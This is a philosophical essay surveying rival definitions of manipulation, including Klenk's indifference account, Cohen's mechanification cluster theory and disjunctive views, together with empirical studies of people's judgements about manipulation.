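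A system's indifference may not be the same thing as a person's. Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, objects that standard accounts of manipulation presuppose an intention or an attitude, and that many cases of algorithmic curation contain neither. Klenk avoids this objection by appealing to functions instead of requiring an attitude. But then the "watch next" feature and Iago are alike only in that the aim of revealing reasons doesn't explain what either does. Iago, unlike the feature, could have cared about Othello's reasons, and we blame him partly because he didn't.

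Klenk (2022), in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, addresses the users' complaint by distinguishing manipulating someone from being manipulated. He holds that behaviour is manipulated if an injustice explains it in the right way. If Iago were a robot, Othello would have the same complaint about how he came by his belief, even if the belief happened to be true. This lets us say that technology manipulated people without settling whether technology has intentions. However, it also gives "manipulation" two common factors, one for those who do it and another for those who undergo it. Klenk suggests that manipulating someone often leads to their being manipulated, since manipulators often act unjustly, but he doesn't claim that it always does.

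### Manipulators who do want to reveal reasons

In one version of Barnhill's story about Janice, the trip is to New York, and her father, Mike, sincerely thinks she *ought* to feel extremely guilty for worrying her parents. Klenk uses this version as an example of open manipulation and says his account classifies it correctly.

This view counts Mike as manipulating Janice if he harps on her parents' fear only because that will make her cancel. But he may keep repeating it because he believes she hasn't grasped how much they will suffer. He would then be choosing his method to reveal what he takes to be a reason, as a persuader does. The view would not count that as manipulation, although a weekend of it still looks like a guilt trip. Noggle's 1996 account had the same trouble with sincere influencers.

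Requiring the reasons to be real would be a poor repair, because the condition is about what influencers are trying to do. A sincere believer in a flat earth tries to show people reasons and fails, but he isn't a manipulator. A more promising repair is to require influencers to take reasonable care that what they present is a reason for the person in front of them, and that it matters as much as they suggest. Mike, who has never asked himself how dangerous New York is, would fail this test. Klenk's earlier terms "careless" and "negligent" suit this version better than "indifferent", since Mike is far from indifferent.

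Klenk's account still needs to specify what reasonable care involves. He acknowledges that he needs to explain more fully what it takes to reveal reasons, and suggests starting from philosophical work on evidence and good deliberation. Franke has also connected Klenk's work with the political tradition of positive liberty, whose defenders hold, roughly, that people are free when they govern themselves by what they really have reason to do. Critics fear that this idea encourages others to decide on people's behalf what they have reason to do. Klenk (2024), in *Liberty, Manipulation, and Algorithmic Transparency*, denies both that his view is aligned with positive liberty and that it would carry the usual risk if it were. He does at least ask influencers only to show people their reasons, not to make people act on them.

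### What else counts as manipulation

Klenk's account has more trouble excluding other kinds of influence. The applicant in the good suit wants to impress the panel, and a guest who tells funny stories at a party wants people to like him. Neither chose his method to reveal reasons, so both are manipulators if indifference is sufficient for manipulation.

Honest advertising is also a problem for Klenk's view. He says a marketer can put up a poster listing a medicine's real benefits without manipulating anyone, even if she doesn't care about the people who read it. But marketers usually choose such posters because they increase sales. Suppose this marketer wants only to sell the medicine but would never use a misleading poster. She treats honesty as a limit on how she sells rather than as an aim. It is therefore unclear whether the aim of revealing reasons "explains" her choice, and the same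 is true of many decent salespeople.

Pressure, such as a threat or a library fine, works by creating reasons, so it is unclear whether it also "reveals" them. If announcing a reason that one has created counts as revealing it, then perhaps the library isn't indifferent, but Irving can say the same about his threat to Tonya. If it doesn't count, the library and Irving are both manipulators, and so is anyone who offers a neighbour twenty dollars to wash a car.

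Klenk also changed his position on coercion. In the draft, he says coercers differ from manipulators because a coercer relies on giving the victim a good reason to comply. In the 2021 article, he accepts that coercion may be a form of manipulation with force added, and says this is not a problem as long as we can still tell the two apart. He may be right, but a definition that covers Cody's "Your money or your life" no longer describes something between persuasion and coercion.

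Klenk's general reply to the objection that his definition counts too much as manipulation is that manipulation, as he defines it, isn't always bad. He accepts that very many economic transactions will turn out to be manipulative, and leaves the question of which ones matter to ethics. This is consistent, but like calling the interview suit harmless manipulation, it leaves the cases people complain about undefined. Klenk thinks it would be unhelpful if every generative AI system turned out to be manipulative, because there is plausibly a line between legitimate and illegitimate uses of them. The same could be said of shops, since there is plausibly a similar line between legitimate and illegitimate ways of selling.

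### Why an absence might unite the cases

Lacking the same aim doesn't usually make things a genuine group, but careless drivers are one because they have all failed in their duty to take care. Indifferent influencers would form a group in the same way if people who influence others ought to help them see their reasons. The draft makes a similar claim, that every manipulator violates a norm of care in dealings between people. This would explain why people who learn they have been manipulated so often say "he would have told me anything", which is a complaint about the manipulator's attitude rather than any particular thing he told them.

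But the norm doesn't seem to apply everywhere. The guest with the funny stories doesn't owe anyone reasons for liking him. Klenk says that context affects whether manipulation is wrong, not whether it is manipulation, so lovers and bantering friends can manipulate each other even where nobody expects them to reveal reasons. Those who do so haven't failed in any duty, and all they share with Iago is that they don't aim to reveal reasons. If the definition included the norm, the party guest would no longer be a manipulator, which most people would welcome. But we would then have to know when people owe each other reasons before we could tell who is manipulating whom, and Klenk wants to identify manipulation without relying on such moral judgements.

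The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests a compromise that combines the manipulator's mindset with a more specific description of the influence. In its simplest form, people would manipulate only if they are indifferent to revealing reasons and their method in fact reveals none. The interview suit would still count as manipulation, but the cases of the bakery worker, the medical poster and the honest table of prices would not. James's case wouldn't count either, because his arguments did show Jacques reasons, even though it was one of the cases that made it seem worth looking at the manipulator in the first place.

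## The family-resemblance view that no definition fits

Defining manipulation by the target's mistakes leaves out Ben and Tonya, and defining it by the manipulator's indifference includes the party guest who tells funny stories. Perhaps these definitions fail because the word "manipulation" has no definition. The idea that a useful word might lack one goes back to Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks on the word "game" in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953).

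Wittgenstein asked what board games, card games, ball games and athletic contests have in common, and told his readers to look for a common feature instead of assuming there must be one. Chess has a winner and a loser, but patience has only one player, and a child who throws a ball against a wall and catches it isn't competing with anyone. Tennis and chess take different skills, and some dice games take none. Ring-a-ring-a-roses is fun, but nobody wins it. From one group of games to the next, some similarities disappear and others appear.

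He compared games to a family in which some people have the same nose and others the same walk or temper. He also compared them to a thread, which is strong because its fibres overlap, although no single fibre runs the whole length. Tactics of manipulation could be related in the same way. Iago's lies are like gaslighting because both plant false beliefs. Gaslighting is like a guilt trip because both work on how the victim sees herself, and a guilt trip is like nagging because both make it unpleasant to refuse. Iago's lies and Leo's nagging might then belong to one class without having much in common.

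The example of games is less secure than it seems. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game, roughly, as voluntarily trying to overcome unnecessary obstacles. Golfers could carry the ball to the hole, but they agree to use clubs because otherwise there would be no game. This definition fits chess, patience and tennis rather well. It doesn't obviously fit ring-a-ring-a-roses, so Suits's defenders have to say that this isn't really a game, much as Dunstan says that pressure isn't really manipulation. Still, it was too early to give up on defining games in 1953, and the same could be true of manipulation now.

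Maurice Mandelbaum raised a different difficulty in 1965. Two people who look alike belong to the same family only if they share ancestors, and shared ancestry isn't a visible feature. Similarly, the members of a class may look as varied as Wittgenstein's games and still share something less visible, such as a purpose or an origin. The indifference Klenk describes would be a common factor of this sort. A list of dissimilar tactics therefore doesn't show that manipulation has no common factor. The family-resemblance theorist also has to show that the less visible candidates fail.

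### Several features, none of them required

Philosophers have made Wittgenstein's comparison more exact with the idea of a cluster concept, which people apply on the basis of several features, none of them necessary. It differs from a disjunctive definition, in which each criterion is sufficient by itself, because no single feature in a cluster has to be sufficient. Trickery, for example, would count towards calling an influence manipulation, but whether the influence was manipulation would also depend on its other features.

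Felicia Ackerman gave an early account of this kind in *The Concept of Manipulativeness* (1995). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, she argued that the term has "combinatorial vagueness", which means that several conditions matter to whether it applies and nobody can say which combinations of them are enough. "Bald" has the more familiar vagueness of degree, because only hair matters but nobody can say how many hairs a man can have and still be bald. William Alston's example of combinatorial vagueness in the 1960s was "religion". Belief in gods, ritual, prayer and a moral code all help to make something a religion, but some religions lack gods, and there is no settled answer about how many of the other features a movement could lack and still be a religion.

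Ackerman's list of conditions associated with manipulation includes inhibiting rational deliberation, being unethical, being deceptive, playing on non-rational impulses, being shrewd and applying pressure. She held that none of the conditions on her list is necessary or sufficient, and the cases already discussed mostly support her. Shrewdness isn't necessary, since Leo's nagging is manipulative without it, and it isn't sufficient, since a chess player's shrewd opening isn't manipulation. The same holds for deception. Sincere emotional blackmail is manipulative but involves no deception, and most people would say that the man who tells a stranger "No clue!" to avoid a conversation deceives him but doesn't manipulate him.

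The inclusion of "unethical" on Ackerman's list is surprising, because most philosophers want to describe manipulation first and judge it afterwards. On Ackerman's approach, wrongness can help make an influence manipulative but is not required, so an interrogator who rightly plays on a terrorist's guilt can still count as manipulating him. But people who disagree only about whether a tactic is wrong may then also disagree about whether it is manipulation.

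The disjunctive account's main fault is that it wrongly counts a case as manipulation whenever any one of its criteria does. A cluster account avoids this by requiring more than one feature. A graphic picture on a cigarette packet can then affect smokers without engaging their deliberation and still not be manipulation, because the picture is in plain view, the smokers know who put it there and why, and nobody is using them for private ends. The imagined subliminal advertisement also bypasses deliberation, but a cluster account can count it as manipulation because it is hidden, it serves the advertiser, and nobody in a cinema expects it.

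However, this repair needs a fairly long list of features. In the eleven-case example, each case had exactly one of three features, so requiring two would have removed every case of manipulation along with every false alarm.

### Operating a person like a machine

Cohen's *The Concept and Ethics of Manipulation* (2025) gives the most elaborate cluster theory. Gorin, whose own definition Cohen criticises at length, has recommended it as a novel approach that treats manipulation as evading traditional conceptual analysis.

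Some definitions of manipulation look at the process by which an influence works, and others at the state in which it leaves the target. Cohen argues that neither settles whether the influence is manipulative. A teacher who gives a simplified and partly false explanation, because the students can't yet follow the true one, uses a misleading process but isn't manipulating anyone. Someone who presents a valid proof, knowing that the listener won't follow it and will be too embarrassed to say so, is manipulating the listener even though the reasoning is flawless. An influence can also be manipulative when its outcome is fitting. A person who has done wrong ought to feel guilty, but someone can still rub it in manipulatively. Cohen concludes from these cases that people who apply the definitions already rely on a practical sense of what manipulation is, which tells them when to look at the process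 and when at the outcome.

Cohen also describes manipulators whose targets reason well throughout. Gabby doesn't mind whether she ends up with option A or option D, but D would greatly benefit Daphne. Daphne gives her good arguments for B, then for C once she is used to B, and finally for D. Gabby finds each step sensible and never notices that Daphne planned the whole sequence. In another case, a beggar follows a family until they go into a shop selling expensive chocolates, and only then asks the father for money. The father already has his hand in his pocket and his children beside him, and he feels this is a good moment to give, as the beggar knew he would. The father often gives to charity and is acting on his own values, but Cohen thinks the beggar has manipulated him.

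Daphne's case is less clear than Cohen makes it. A tutor may also lead a pupil to a difficult theorem by easy steps without saying where they lead, and that seems to be good teaching. The differences are that Daphne wants something for herself, that she hides the destination because it might put Gabby off, and that Gabby didn't ask for lessons. It is hard to say which of these makes her conduct manipulative, and perhaps no single one does, as a cluster theorist would expect.

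According to Cohen (2025), in *Manipulation as Conceptual Metaphor*, people recognise in such cases influence that looks like operating a machine, a metaphor he calls "mechanification". A conceptual metaphor organises how people think about something, as well as how they talk about it. George Lakoff and Mark Johnson, who made the idea well known in 1980, pointed out that English speakers attack positions, defend claims and win arguments because they think of arguing as a kind of war. Similarly, we say that manipulators push people's buttons or pull their strings. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Cohen regards the mechanification metaphor as constitutive of the concept of manipulation, so that seeing an act as manipulation involves seeing it as mechanification.

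Cohen thinks the metaphor fits only some cases in which someone influences another person without arguments. Arguments come with tones of voice, smiles and timing, and he thinks persuasion and other influence are often aspects of a single act. A friendly pat on a colleague's shoulder at a difficult moment is ordinary encouragement. But the friend might start to give the pat just before asking for favours, then give it only at those times, and finally practise it because he has noticed that it works. At some point people would begin to see him as working the colleague like a machine. Cohen thinks there is such a threshold, but that so many things affect it, in so many ways, that we can tell only by perception when someone has crossed it.

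The Stanford Encyclopedia lists six features that affect how far people see an influence as mechanification:

- the influencer intends to influence the target "in a mechanifying way";
- the influence works by getting into the target's head;
- it exploits the target's psychological vulnerabilities;
- it is not transparent;
- it has effects that the target doesn't want;
- it differs from what one would expect in the situation.

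Cohen himself gives ten criteria. The other four are how intense the intention is, whether the influence bypasses or subverts rational control, whether the influencer acts for his own sake, and whether he makes the target a pawn in a grand plan. The more of the ten an influence meets, the closer it is to a prototype of manipulation. Influences therefore lie on a continuum from Iago's manipulation to a frank exchange of reasons, with no clear boundary between the two.

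Cohen wants a purely descriptive concept of manipulation, so nothing on his list corresponds to Ackerman's "unethical". His *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation* extends the denial of a common factor to ethics, arguing that no feature that makes acts wrong is present in all manipulation.

### Twenty combinations

To see how far a cluster differs from a disjunctive definition, suppose that each of the six features is simply present or absent, and that an influence is manipulative if it has at least three of them. There are 20 ways to choose three features from six:

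6! / (3! × 3!) = 720 / 36 = 20

An influence has at least three features exactly when it has all the features in at least one of these 20 sets. So the rule is equivalent to a disjunctive definition with 20 disjuncts, such as "exploits a vulnerability *and* is not transparent *and* has unwanted effects". With Cohen's ten criteria there would be 120. No single feature is necessary or sufficient under this rule, but the whole disjunction is both. A simple cluster is therefore a disjunctive definition, with longer disjuncts and many more of them.

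Cluster rules have the same form as ordinary disjunctive and conjunctive accounts but differ in how many features they require. A disjunctive account requires only one, a conjunctive account requires all of them, and a cluster rule requires some number in between. Cluster rules can therefore exclude cases that a disjunctive account wrongly counts as manipulation. They do so by making each disjunct more demanding, which a disjunctivist is also free to do.

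The table applies the rule to six familiar cases. Other ways of scoring them would also be reasonable. The last column gives double weight to the first two features.

| Case | Intends to operate the target | Gets into the target's head | Exploits a vulnerability | Not transparent | Unwanted effects | Unexpected | Features | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iago's plot | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | 6 | 8 |
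| The beggar at the chocolate shop | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | 5 | 7 |
| Leo nagging Nora | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no | 3 | 4 |
| "No clue!" | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes | 3 | 3 |
| Graphic cigarette warning | no | yes | no | no | yes | no | 2 | 3 |
| Interview suit | no | yes | no | no | no | no | 1 | 2 |

Leo and the liar who says "No clue!" have the same number of features. Requiring three would count both as manipulators, while requiring four would exclude Leo too. If the features are weighted and manipulation requires a score of at least 4, Leo is a manipulator and the liar isn't. This agrees with Cohen's explanation of the lie, which is that the liar gives no thought to how the other person's mind works.

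But a weighted rule is also equivalent to a disjunctive definition. A score of 4 requires both of the heavier features, or one of them with any two of the others, or all four lighter features, which makes 1 + 12 + 1 = 14 combinations. Any fixed rule can be rewritten this way. Six yes-or-no features allow only 2⁶ = 64 profiles, so we can list the ones the rule accepts and join them with "or".

### Degrees, weights and an open list

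A defender of the cluster view can reply that manipulation doesn't work like the table, for three reasons, some better than others: features come in degrees, they have no fixed weights, and people may add to the list as they meet new kinds of influence.

A definition is still possible if the features vary continuously. Nobody can list every profile, but a formula can replace the list. We could measure how strongly each feature is present, multiply by its weight, add up the results and call the influence manipulative when the total passes a threshold. Passing the threshold would then be a necessary and sufficient condition for manipulation, though a vague one if the threshold is vague.

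Manipulation could have a definition even though some cases are more typical than others. In 1983, the psychologists Sharon Armstrong, Lila Gleitman and Henry Gleitman found that people rated 3 as a better example of an odd number than 447, although "odd number" has an exact definition. The psychologist James Hampton has defended a closer link between typicality and membership, at least for vague categories, with a "threshold" version of prototype theory, in which something belongs to a category if it resembles the prototype closely enough. If he is right, people may well judge manipulation by its resemblance to a prototype. But a fixed threshold of resemblance would still give us a rule for what counts as manipulation.

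The reply about weights is better, because a feature can count in opposite directions in different cases. Cohen describes Michael, who thinks Rachel should stop looking for jobs and take a master's degree. The advice is excellent, and Michael plans to do the same. But Rachel compulsively does the opposite of whatever he does, so he hides his enthusiasm to get her to take the advice. Cohen thinks this makes him manipulative. A surgeon may hide her enthusiasm for an operation so that the patient can make up his own mind. Concealing an attitude makes Michael more manipulative but the surgeon less so, so no fixed weight for "not transparent" gives the right result in both cases.

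A critic could suggest a more precise feature, such as concealing an attitude *in order to steer* the other person, which Michael does and the surgeon doesn't. This distinguishes the two cases, but the next pair may need another qualification. Cohen answers that the parameters interact in countless ways, so we have to judge cases by perception rather than by a formula.

If the features interact without any pattern, it is hard to explain how people learn the word. Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith made this point about moral terms in 2000. Children learn a word from a limited number of examples and mostly agree when they apply it to new ones, so they must be picking up some pattern. The cluster theorist can accept this and say that the pattern may be too complicated for anyone to state, much as people can recognise a friend's face but can't describe it well enough for a stranger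 to recognise it. That seems plausible, but it means only that a definition would be too long to be useful, which is a weaker claim than that no definition exists.

An open list of features helps the family-resemblance view for a similar reason. Before websites existed, nobody would have cited a subscription that takes a minute to start and an afternoon to cancel as an example of manipulation. If people can keep adding features drawn from new examples, no list of combinations is final. But disjunctivists can extend their list too, and both sides then need a reason for adding one feature and not another.

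Philosophers of art have had almost the same argument. In *"Art" as a Cluster Concept* (2000), Berys Gaut listed ten criteria that count towards something being art, including having positive aesthetic qualities such as beauty, expressing emotion, being intellectually challenging, showing skill and belonging to an established art form. Meeting all ten is enough, and so is meeting some smaller sets, but no single criterion is necessary. Gaut concluded that art can't be defined by individually necessary and jointly sufficient conditions. Stephen Davies and others objected that such an account is compatible with a disjunctive definition. In 2010, Francis Longworth and Andrea Scarantino accepted the point and recast the cluster account as an openly disjunctive theory.

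The dispute over art is partly about what counts as a definition. Gaut can still conclude that art has no definition if he means a traditional one, a short list of conditions that every work of art meets. His critics are also right that joining the sufficient sets of conditions with "or" would give a necessary and sufficient condition, if anyone could complete the list of sets. The same is true of manipulation, so "no definition fits" is best read as the claim that no short, explanatory definition fits.

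Wittgenstein anticipated this move. If someone said that games do have something in common, namely the disjunction of all their shared properties, he would reply that this was only playing with words, like saying that the overlapping of the fibres runs through the whole thread. He was right that merely listing the 20 combinations explains nothing. The rule that generates them is more informative. From it we can tell that an influence with six features is a clearer case than one with three, and which further facts would strengthen a doubtful charge of manipulation. We can't learn either from the definition "trickery or pressure". So the calculation shows that a simple cluster is logically a disjunctive definition, but a cluster theorist can still explain more than a disjunctivist who stops at the list.

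That advantage depends on having a reason for the choice of features, because the arithmetic would be the same if we replaced "gets into the target's head" with an irrelevant feature such as "happens on a Tuesday". Cohen's reason is that his features make an influence look like operating a machine.

### Whether mechanification is a common factor

This reason threatens the claim that manipulation has no common factor. If all manipulation and no other influence resembles operating a machine, and this resemblance explains why people group the cases together, then mechanification meets every condition for a common factor. Cohen (2025), in *Manipulation and Respect for Persons*, calls treating others as if they were machines the essence of manipulation. If that is right, family resemblance would describe only the many ways people can treat others like machines.

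It would also be an appealing common factor. The disjunctive view can't easily explain why English speakers extended a word for handling things to both lies and pressure. Cohen can say that both seemed to them like operating a device, either by giving it false inputs or by pushing on it until it moves. Claudia Mills's remark that manipulators treat reasons as causal levers fits this explanation.

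Cohen's text suggests the answer that perception constitutes the concept. On this view, mechanification is a way of seeing an influence, not a further ingredient in it. All funny jokes strike people as funny, but no one would offer this as the common factor of humour, because we want to know what makes them funny. Similarly, the machine metaphor might be apt for all manipulation while the features that make it apt vary from case to case.

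This answer is only partly successful. We learn almost nothing about jokes from "it strikes people as funny", but we do learn something about manipulation from "it is like operating a machine", which draws attention to whether the influencer treats the other person's responses as effects to produce. If the metaphor has that much content, we can give a short definition of manipulation as influence that the metaphor aptly describes. Cohen seems to need the metaphor to have this content, because if it meant only "people see this as manipulation", it couldn't explain why his features belong together. That makes his theory a unified account whose common factor depends on how people see things.

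One worry about using mechanification as the common factor is that it might include coercion, since a man who hands over his purse at gunpoint also does what someone made him do. Cohen reasonably replies that coercion overcomes the target's resistance and depresses their agency, while manipulation undermines resistance and sets the target's own mechanisms to work. A robber needs hardly any understanding of how his victim thinks, but the beggar at the chocolate shop needs a good deal.

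Neuroscientists who control a man through a chip in his brain pose a stranger problem. They treat him as much like a machine as anyone could, but Todd thinks it would be odd to call them manipulative people. Cohen could reply that they literally operate the man, so the metaphor of operating him doesn't apply. This reply neatly separates ordinary manipulation from the reprogramming of minds.

Fines are harder to exclude. Officials call incentives levers, and a library that sets its late fee by seeing which amount brings the most books back is treating borrowers rather like a mechanism. Most people wouldn't call the fee manipulation. Cohen can point to missing features, since the fee is public and expected and doesn't depend on anyone's weaknesses. But then the features decide the case, even though the metaphor fits quite well.

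The theory is also slightly circular. One of the features that make an influence look like mechanification is the intention to influence someone "in a mechanifying way", and we can't recognise that intention without already knowing what mechanifying is. The circularity need not be vicious, since intending to insult someone also helps to make a remark an insult. Cohen accepts in any case that we need a practical grasp of manipulation before we can analyse it, but a reader who lacks that grasp can't get it from the list.

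### Cases without an answer

A concept with no boundary gives little guidance in hard cases, which are the ones people need help with, since no one needs a theory to recognize that Iago is manipulative. A manager who puts salad at eye level may want to know whether she is manipulating her customers. On Cohen's theory, she may learn only that her conduct has some of the features of manipulation and falls somewhere between the clear cases and the clear non-cases.

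Cohen expects agreement about paradigm cases and regards some disagreement about the others as legitimate. He asks readers only to see why others might plausibly call the doubtful examples in his book manipulation. This is a sensible attitude to borderline cases, because if two people know everything about the salad and still disagree, there may be no fact that either has missed.

He can also answer that definitions don't do much better. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein suggested that an effort to influence choices is manipulative to the extent that it doesn't "sufficiently engage or appeal to" people's capacity for reflection. Cohen observes that what is sufficient depends on prevailing norms, which vary with the relationship and the situation. Sunstein's definition therefore leaves open the hard question of what counts as sufficient. Noggle's appeal to ideals for emotions has a similar problem,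 since there is no precise standard for how strongly someone may urge a partner to give the relationship another chance.

But some definitions do help. To apply Noggle's mistake account, we need to find out whether Ben acted against his own judgement when he bought the phone. If he didn't, and made no other mistake, the account gives a definite answer. Some people will disagree with that answer, but they can say what is wrong with it. If someone says only that Leo's nagging has three features out of six, or three out of ten, Ben has nothing to dispute yet.

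The appeal to perception creates a further difficulty, because people often fail to see manipulation. Gabby has no idea that Daphne planned her route from B to D. Many people who had lived with a gaslighter for years saw the behaviour as manipulation only after learning the word for it. If seeing an influence as mechanification makes it manipulation, it seems that nobody had manipulated them until then. Cohen should say that what counts is how the influence would look to someone who knew the facts, just as a ripe tomato is red in a dark cupboard because it would look red in daylight. Gabby would probably feel used if she found out. But well-informed people don't all see influence alike. A sales manager with thirty years' experience may know every detail of a tactic and see it only as good service.

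Wittgenstein thought that a word could be useful without a boundary. People could tell one another to walk ten paces before anyone defined a pace as 75 centimetres, and those who want an exact length for some purpose can still set one. He added that drawing a boundary doesn't reveal one that was there all along.

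## What ordinary judgements and practical purposes can settle

Where someone should draw the boundary of manipulation depends partly on why they are drawing it. A philosopher defining the word as people use it makes a mistake by leaving out nagging, but a hospital writing a rule for the staff who recruit research subjects can leave it out if they never nag. Some of the disagreement about manipulation may therefore be about what a definition is for. The rest should depend on how people use the word, which psychologists can study.

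### Testing definitions against cases

Most philosophers who write about manipulation use the method of cases. They propose conditions for manipulation, describe a real or imaginary case, and check whether the conditions match the judgement people would make about it. If not, they change the conditions or dispute the judgement.

Barnhill does this more openly than most. Starting from Noggle's 1996 account, she imagines that Janice's father secretly gives her the drug ecstasy, which makes her so agreeable that she cancels her trip. He has made her emotions fall short of an ideal, but Barnhill doesn't think that drugging people manipulates them, so she adds that the influence must be direct. In another case, a stranger at a clearance sale grabs the same coat as you and says angrily that you'll be sorry if you don't let go. You let go, although you don't believe he would hurt you. Barnhill calls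 this intimidation, not manipulation. She thinks that simple lying isn't manipulation either, and excludes both by name. By the end of the draft she has numbered twelve formulations, and she jokes that she will answer readers' further counterexamples by saying that the concept is combinatorially vague after all.

She admits that the exclusions look ad hoc, but suggests that the core concept may include lying and intimidation, which are so common and distinctive that people have given them names of their own. Similarly, few people would call a square a rectangle, although it is one. If that is right, people who won't call a lie manipulation may only be choosing the more informative word. This matters to the dispute between Noggle, who counts every lie as manipulation, and Cohen, who doesn't count "No clue!". Asking people what they would call the lie won't settle the dispute, so it would be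 better to ask whether the liar *also* manipulated the passer-by.

Verdicts also differ from person to person. One critic described Lars von Trier's film *Antichrist* as "cheaply manipulative", whereas Barnhill finds his films sad and disturbing but not manipulative. She thought that some of Barack Obama's "Yes We Can" speeches were manipulative because they gave people more hope than their content justified. Most of her friends thought the hope was justified, while others agreed with her that it wasn't but saw nothing wrong with feeling it. They could all accept Noggle's account and still disagree about how hopeful people should have been, so people can disagree about whether something is manipulative without disagreeing about what manipulation is.

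Fleur Jongepier and Klenk, in a 2022 chapter on online manipulation, have more general doubts about the method. It assumes that a concept is built out of simpler ones, as "bachelor" is built out of "unmarried" and "man". If manipulation isn't like that, counterexamples will keep turning up until the surviving definition is too thin to be informative. The method also treats "our" intuitions as evidence, though these are mostly the intuitions of philosophers in rich, educated, Western democracies, and people in other places or periods may not share them. Manipulation may also be especially unsuited to definition, an attempt Kligman and Culver called a "fruitless endeavour".

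Jongepier and Klenk don't go that far, because they think there are core cases, such as Othello's. They borrow a comparison from the philosopher Sophie Grace Chappell, that geologists study mountains even though no one can say exactly where hills stop and mountains begin. This suggests that we can study manipulation despite its borderline cases, but it doesn't help much with the common factor. Clear cases of mountains all rise high above the land around them, but it is hard to see what nagging and gaslighting share, even though both are fairly clear cases of manipulation.

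### Definitions made for a purpose

Klenk distinguishes two standards for judging a definition. The narrow standard is whether it captures all and only the relevant cases, even if nobody can use it in practice. The broad standard also includes the practical and moral effects of adopting it.

The broad standard comes from work on conceptual engineering, the deliberate revision of concepts. Astronomers did something similar in 2006, when they voted for a definition of "planet" that excluded Pluto. They were deciding how to use the word from then on, so the fact that most people had always called Pluto a planet was not an objection.

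Klenk compares definitions to searchlights, because each brings some things into view and leaves others in the dark. Designers who think of manipulation as hidden influence will look for concealed features, while those who think of it as social pressure will look for different ones, which may be in plain view. A definition can also have bad moral consequences. If an influence stops being manipulation once the target notices it, the obvious remedy is to train people to notice, which shifts the burden from the manipulator to the victim. Klenk considers this a reason against the hidden-influence definition even if someone could revise it to classify cases correctly. On the narrow standard, it would not be a reason, because an unwelcome consequence doesn't make a description false.

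A disjunctive account does badly on the narrow standard, because it inherits the false positives of each criterion and doesn't explain what the cases share. It does better on the broad standard. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the list they adopted in *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021), which covers bypassing reason, trickery and pressure, may be too broad, but a list that sometimes flags cases that aren't manipulation can still be a good way to detect it.

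How good a list is depends on the cost of each kind of error. Suppose that missing a case is *k* times as bad as a false alarm. In the earlier example of seven manipulative and four innocent cases, the total costs are then:

- any of the three criteria: 4 (four false alarms)
- trickery or pressure: *k* + 1 (one miss and one false alarm)
- trickery alone: 4*k* (four misses)

Trickery alone is best if *k* is less than 1/3, as it might be for someone deciding whom to punish. "Trickery or pressure" is best if *k* is between 1/3 and 3. The full list is best if *k* is more than 3, as it might be for a company checking its own product before release. People with different purposes can therefore reasonably choose different definitions without disagreeing about any case.

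However, we can't count misses and false alarms without already knowing which cases are manipulation, so the broad standard can't simply replace the narrow one. Klenk also includes accuracy about cases in the broad standard. He thinks it is unresolved how much weight accuracy should have relative to usefulness, and he doubts that anyone yet has a theory of how to choose between definitions.

Klenk concludes that disjunctive definitions are problematic on both standards, partly because they would be hard to put into practice. Software can flag hate speech using a long list of signs, and similar software might flag manipulation. But "you promised to give it to me!" can be part of a guilt trip or an innocent conversation, and the words alone don't show which. This is a good objection to relying on such software, but not really to disjunctive definitions. Klenk's own account would have the same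 problem, because the words don't show why the speaker chose them either.

We may be able to settle some practical questions without defining manipulation. Jongepier and Klenk report in their 2022 edited volume, *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*, that Barnhill now thinks whether an online influence is really manipulation may not be the most productive question. She suggests finding out what worries people when they call it manipulative, and then asking whether that kind of influence is a problem and why. This is sensible advice for someone who has to decide what to do about a "watch next" feature. Following it would also produce evidence about whether manipulation has a common factor. If some people complain that a website fooled them and others that it wore them down, that gives some support to the disjunctive view, but if they turn out to have the same complaint about both kinds of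 influence, a unified account looks better.

### What people have told researchers

Experimental philosophers use empirical methods for philosophical purposes. They often study ordinary people's judgements about a concept, as Sytsma, Reuter and Willemsen explain in *Experimental Philosophy*. The psychologist Magda Osman has collected many people's beliefs about manipulation, partly with Christos Bechlivanidis, but her studies concern influence that works unconsciously.

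In *Overstepping the boundaries of free choice*, Osman asked 399 people in Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States to describe a typical situation in which someone had used psychological research on the unconscious to manipulate behaviour. About 45 percent described marketing and 18 percent described research. Of the 106 people who mentioned advertising, 45 percent referred to subliminal messages or something similar.

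She then chose sixteen of the examples and asked another 198 people to rate, from 0 to 10, how far the influence in each was unconscious, and how far the behaviour was a free choice, resulted from intentions formed beforehand, and was under conscious control. Osman expected people who gave higher ratings for unconscious influence to give lower ratings for the other three. Overall, she found no such relationship. A further study asked 100 people in the United Kingdom the same four questions, and the pattern depended on the setting. In political examples, for instance, people rated freedom and conscious control higher than unconscious influence, but in therapy examples they rated them lower.

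In *Folk beliefs about where manipulation outside of awareness occurs*, Osman and Bechlivanidis asked 961 people of 46 nationalities about an occasion when they suspected someone had manipulated them without their awareness. Marketing accounted for 45 percent of the answers, research and media for 11 percent each, politics for 3 percent and therapy for 2 percent. Participants generally believed they had kept some free choice. *Public perceptions of manipulations on behavior outside of awareness* reports three more studies, with 222, 377 and 283 people. Participants thinking about people in general suspected this kind of manipulation most in research and therapy, while those thinking about their own experiences suspected it most in media and marketing.

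Age, politics, religion and education made little difference to the ratings in these studies, which slightly weakens the worry that people's intuitions vary from group to group. But participants agreed on where unconscious manipulation happens and what it is like, not on what counts as manipulation. The researchers had asked about unconscious influence, so participants had no reason to mention influence that people notice, such as a child's nagging. Judgements about free choice are also different from judgements about manipulation. Ben could say both that he freely chose to buy the phone and that Leo manipulated him into it.

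Dekker (2024), in *Steps towards understanding perceived manipulation in environmental government communication*, came closer to testing the concept. In this master's thesis, which Klenk co-supervised, 100 Dutch people judged an invented campaign that used social norms to influence energy use. Some saw a version that gave reasons for the campaign's goal, and others saw one that didn't. The campaign came from either the government or an energy company. Participants rated on five-point scales how manipulative it was, and how far it bypassed reason, was covert, tricked people, and showed indifference to giving them reasons.

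Dekker's summary overstates the evidence when it calls indifference and bypassing reason empirically supported determinants of perceived manipulation. Bypassing reason only just met the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = .043), and indifference didn't meet it (*p* = .071). Neither did covertness or trickery, although participants often mentioned them when describing manipulation in their own words.

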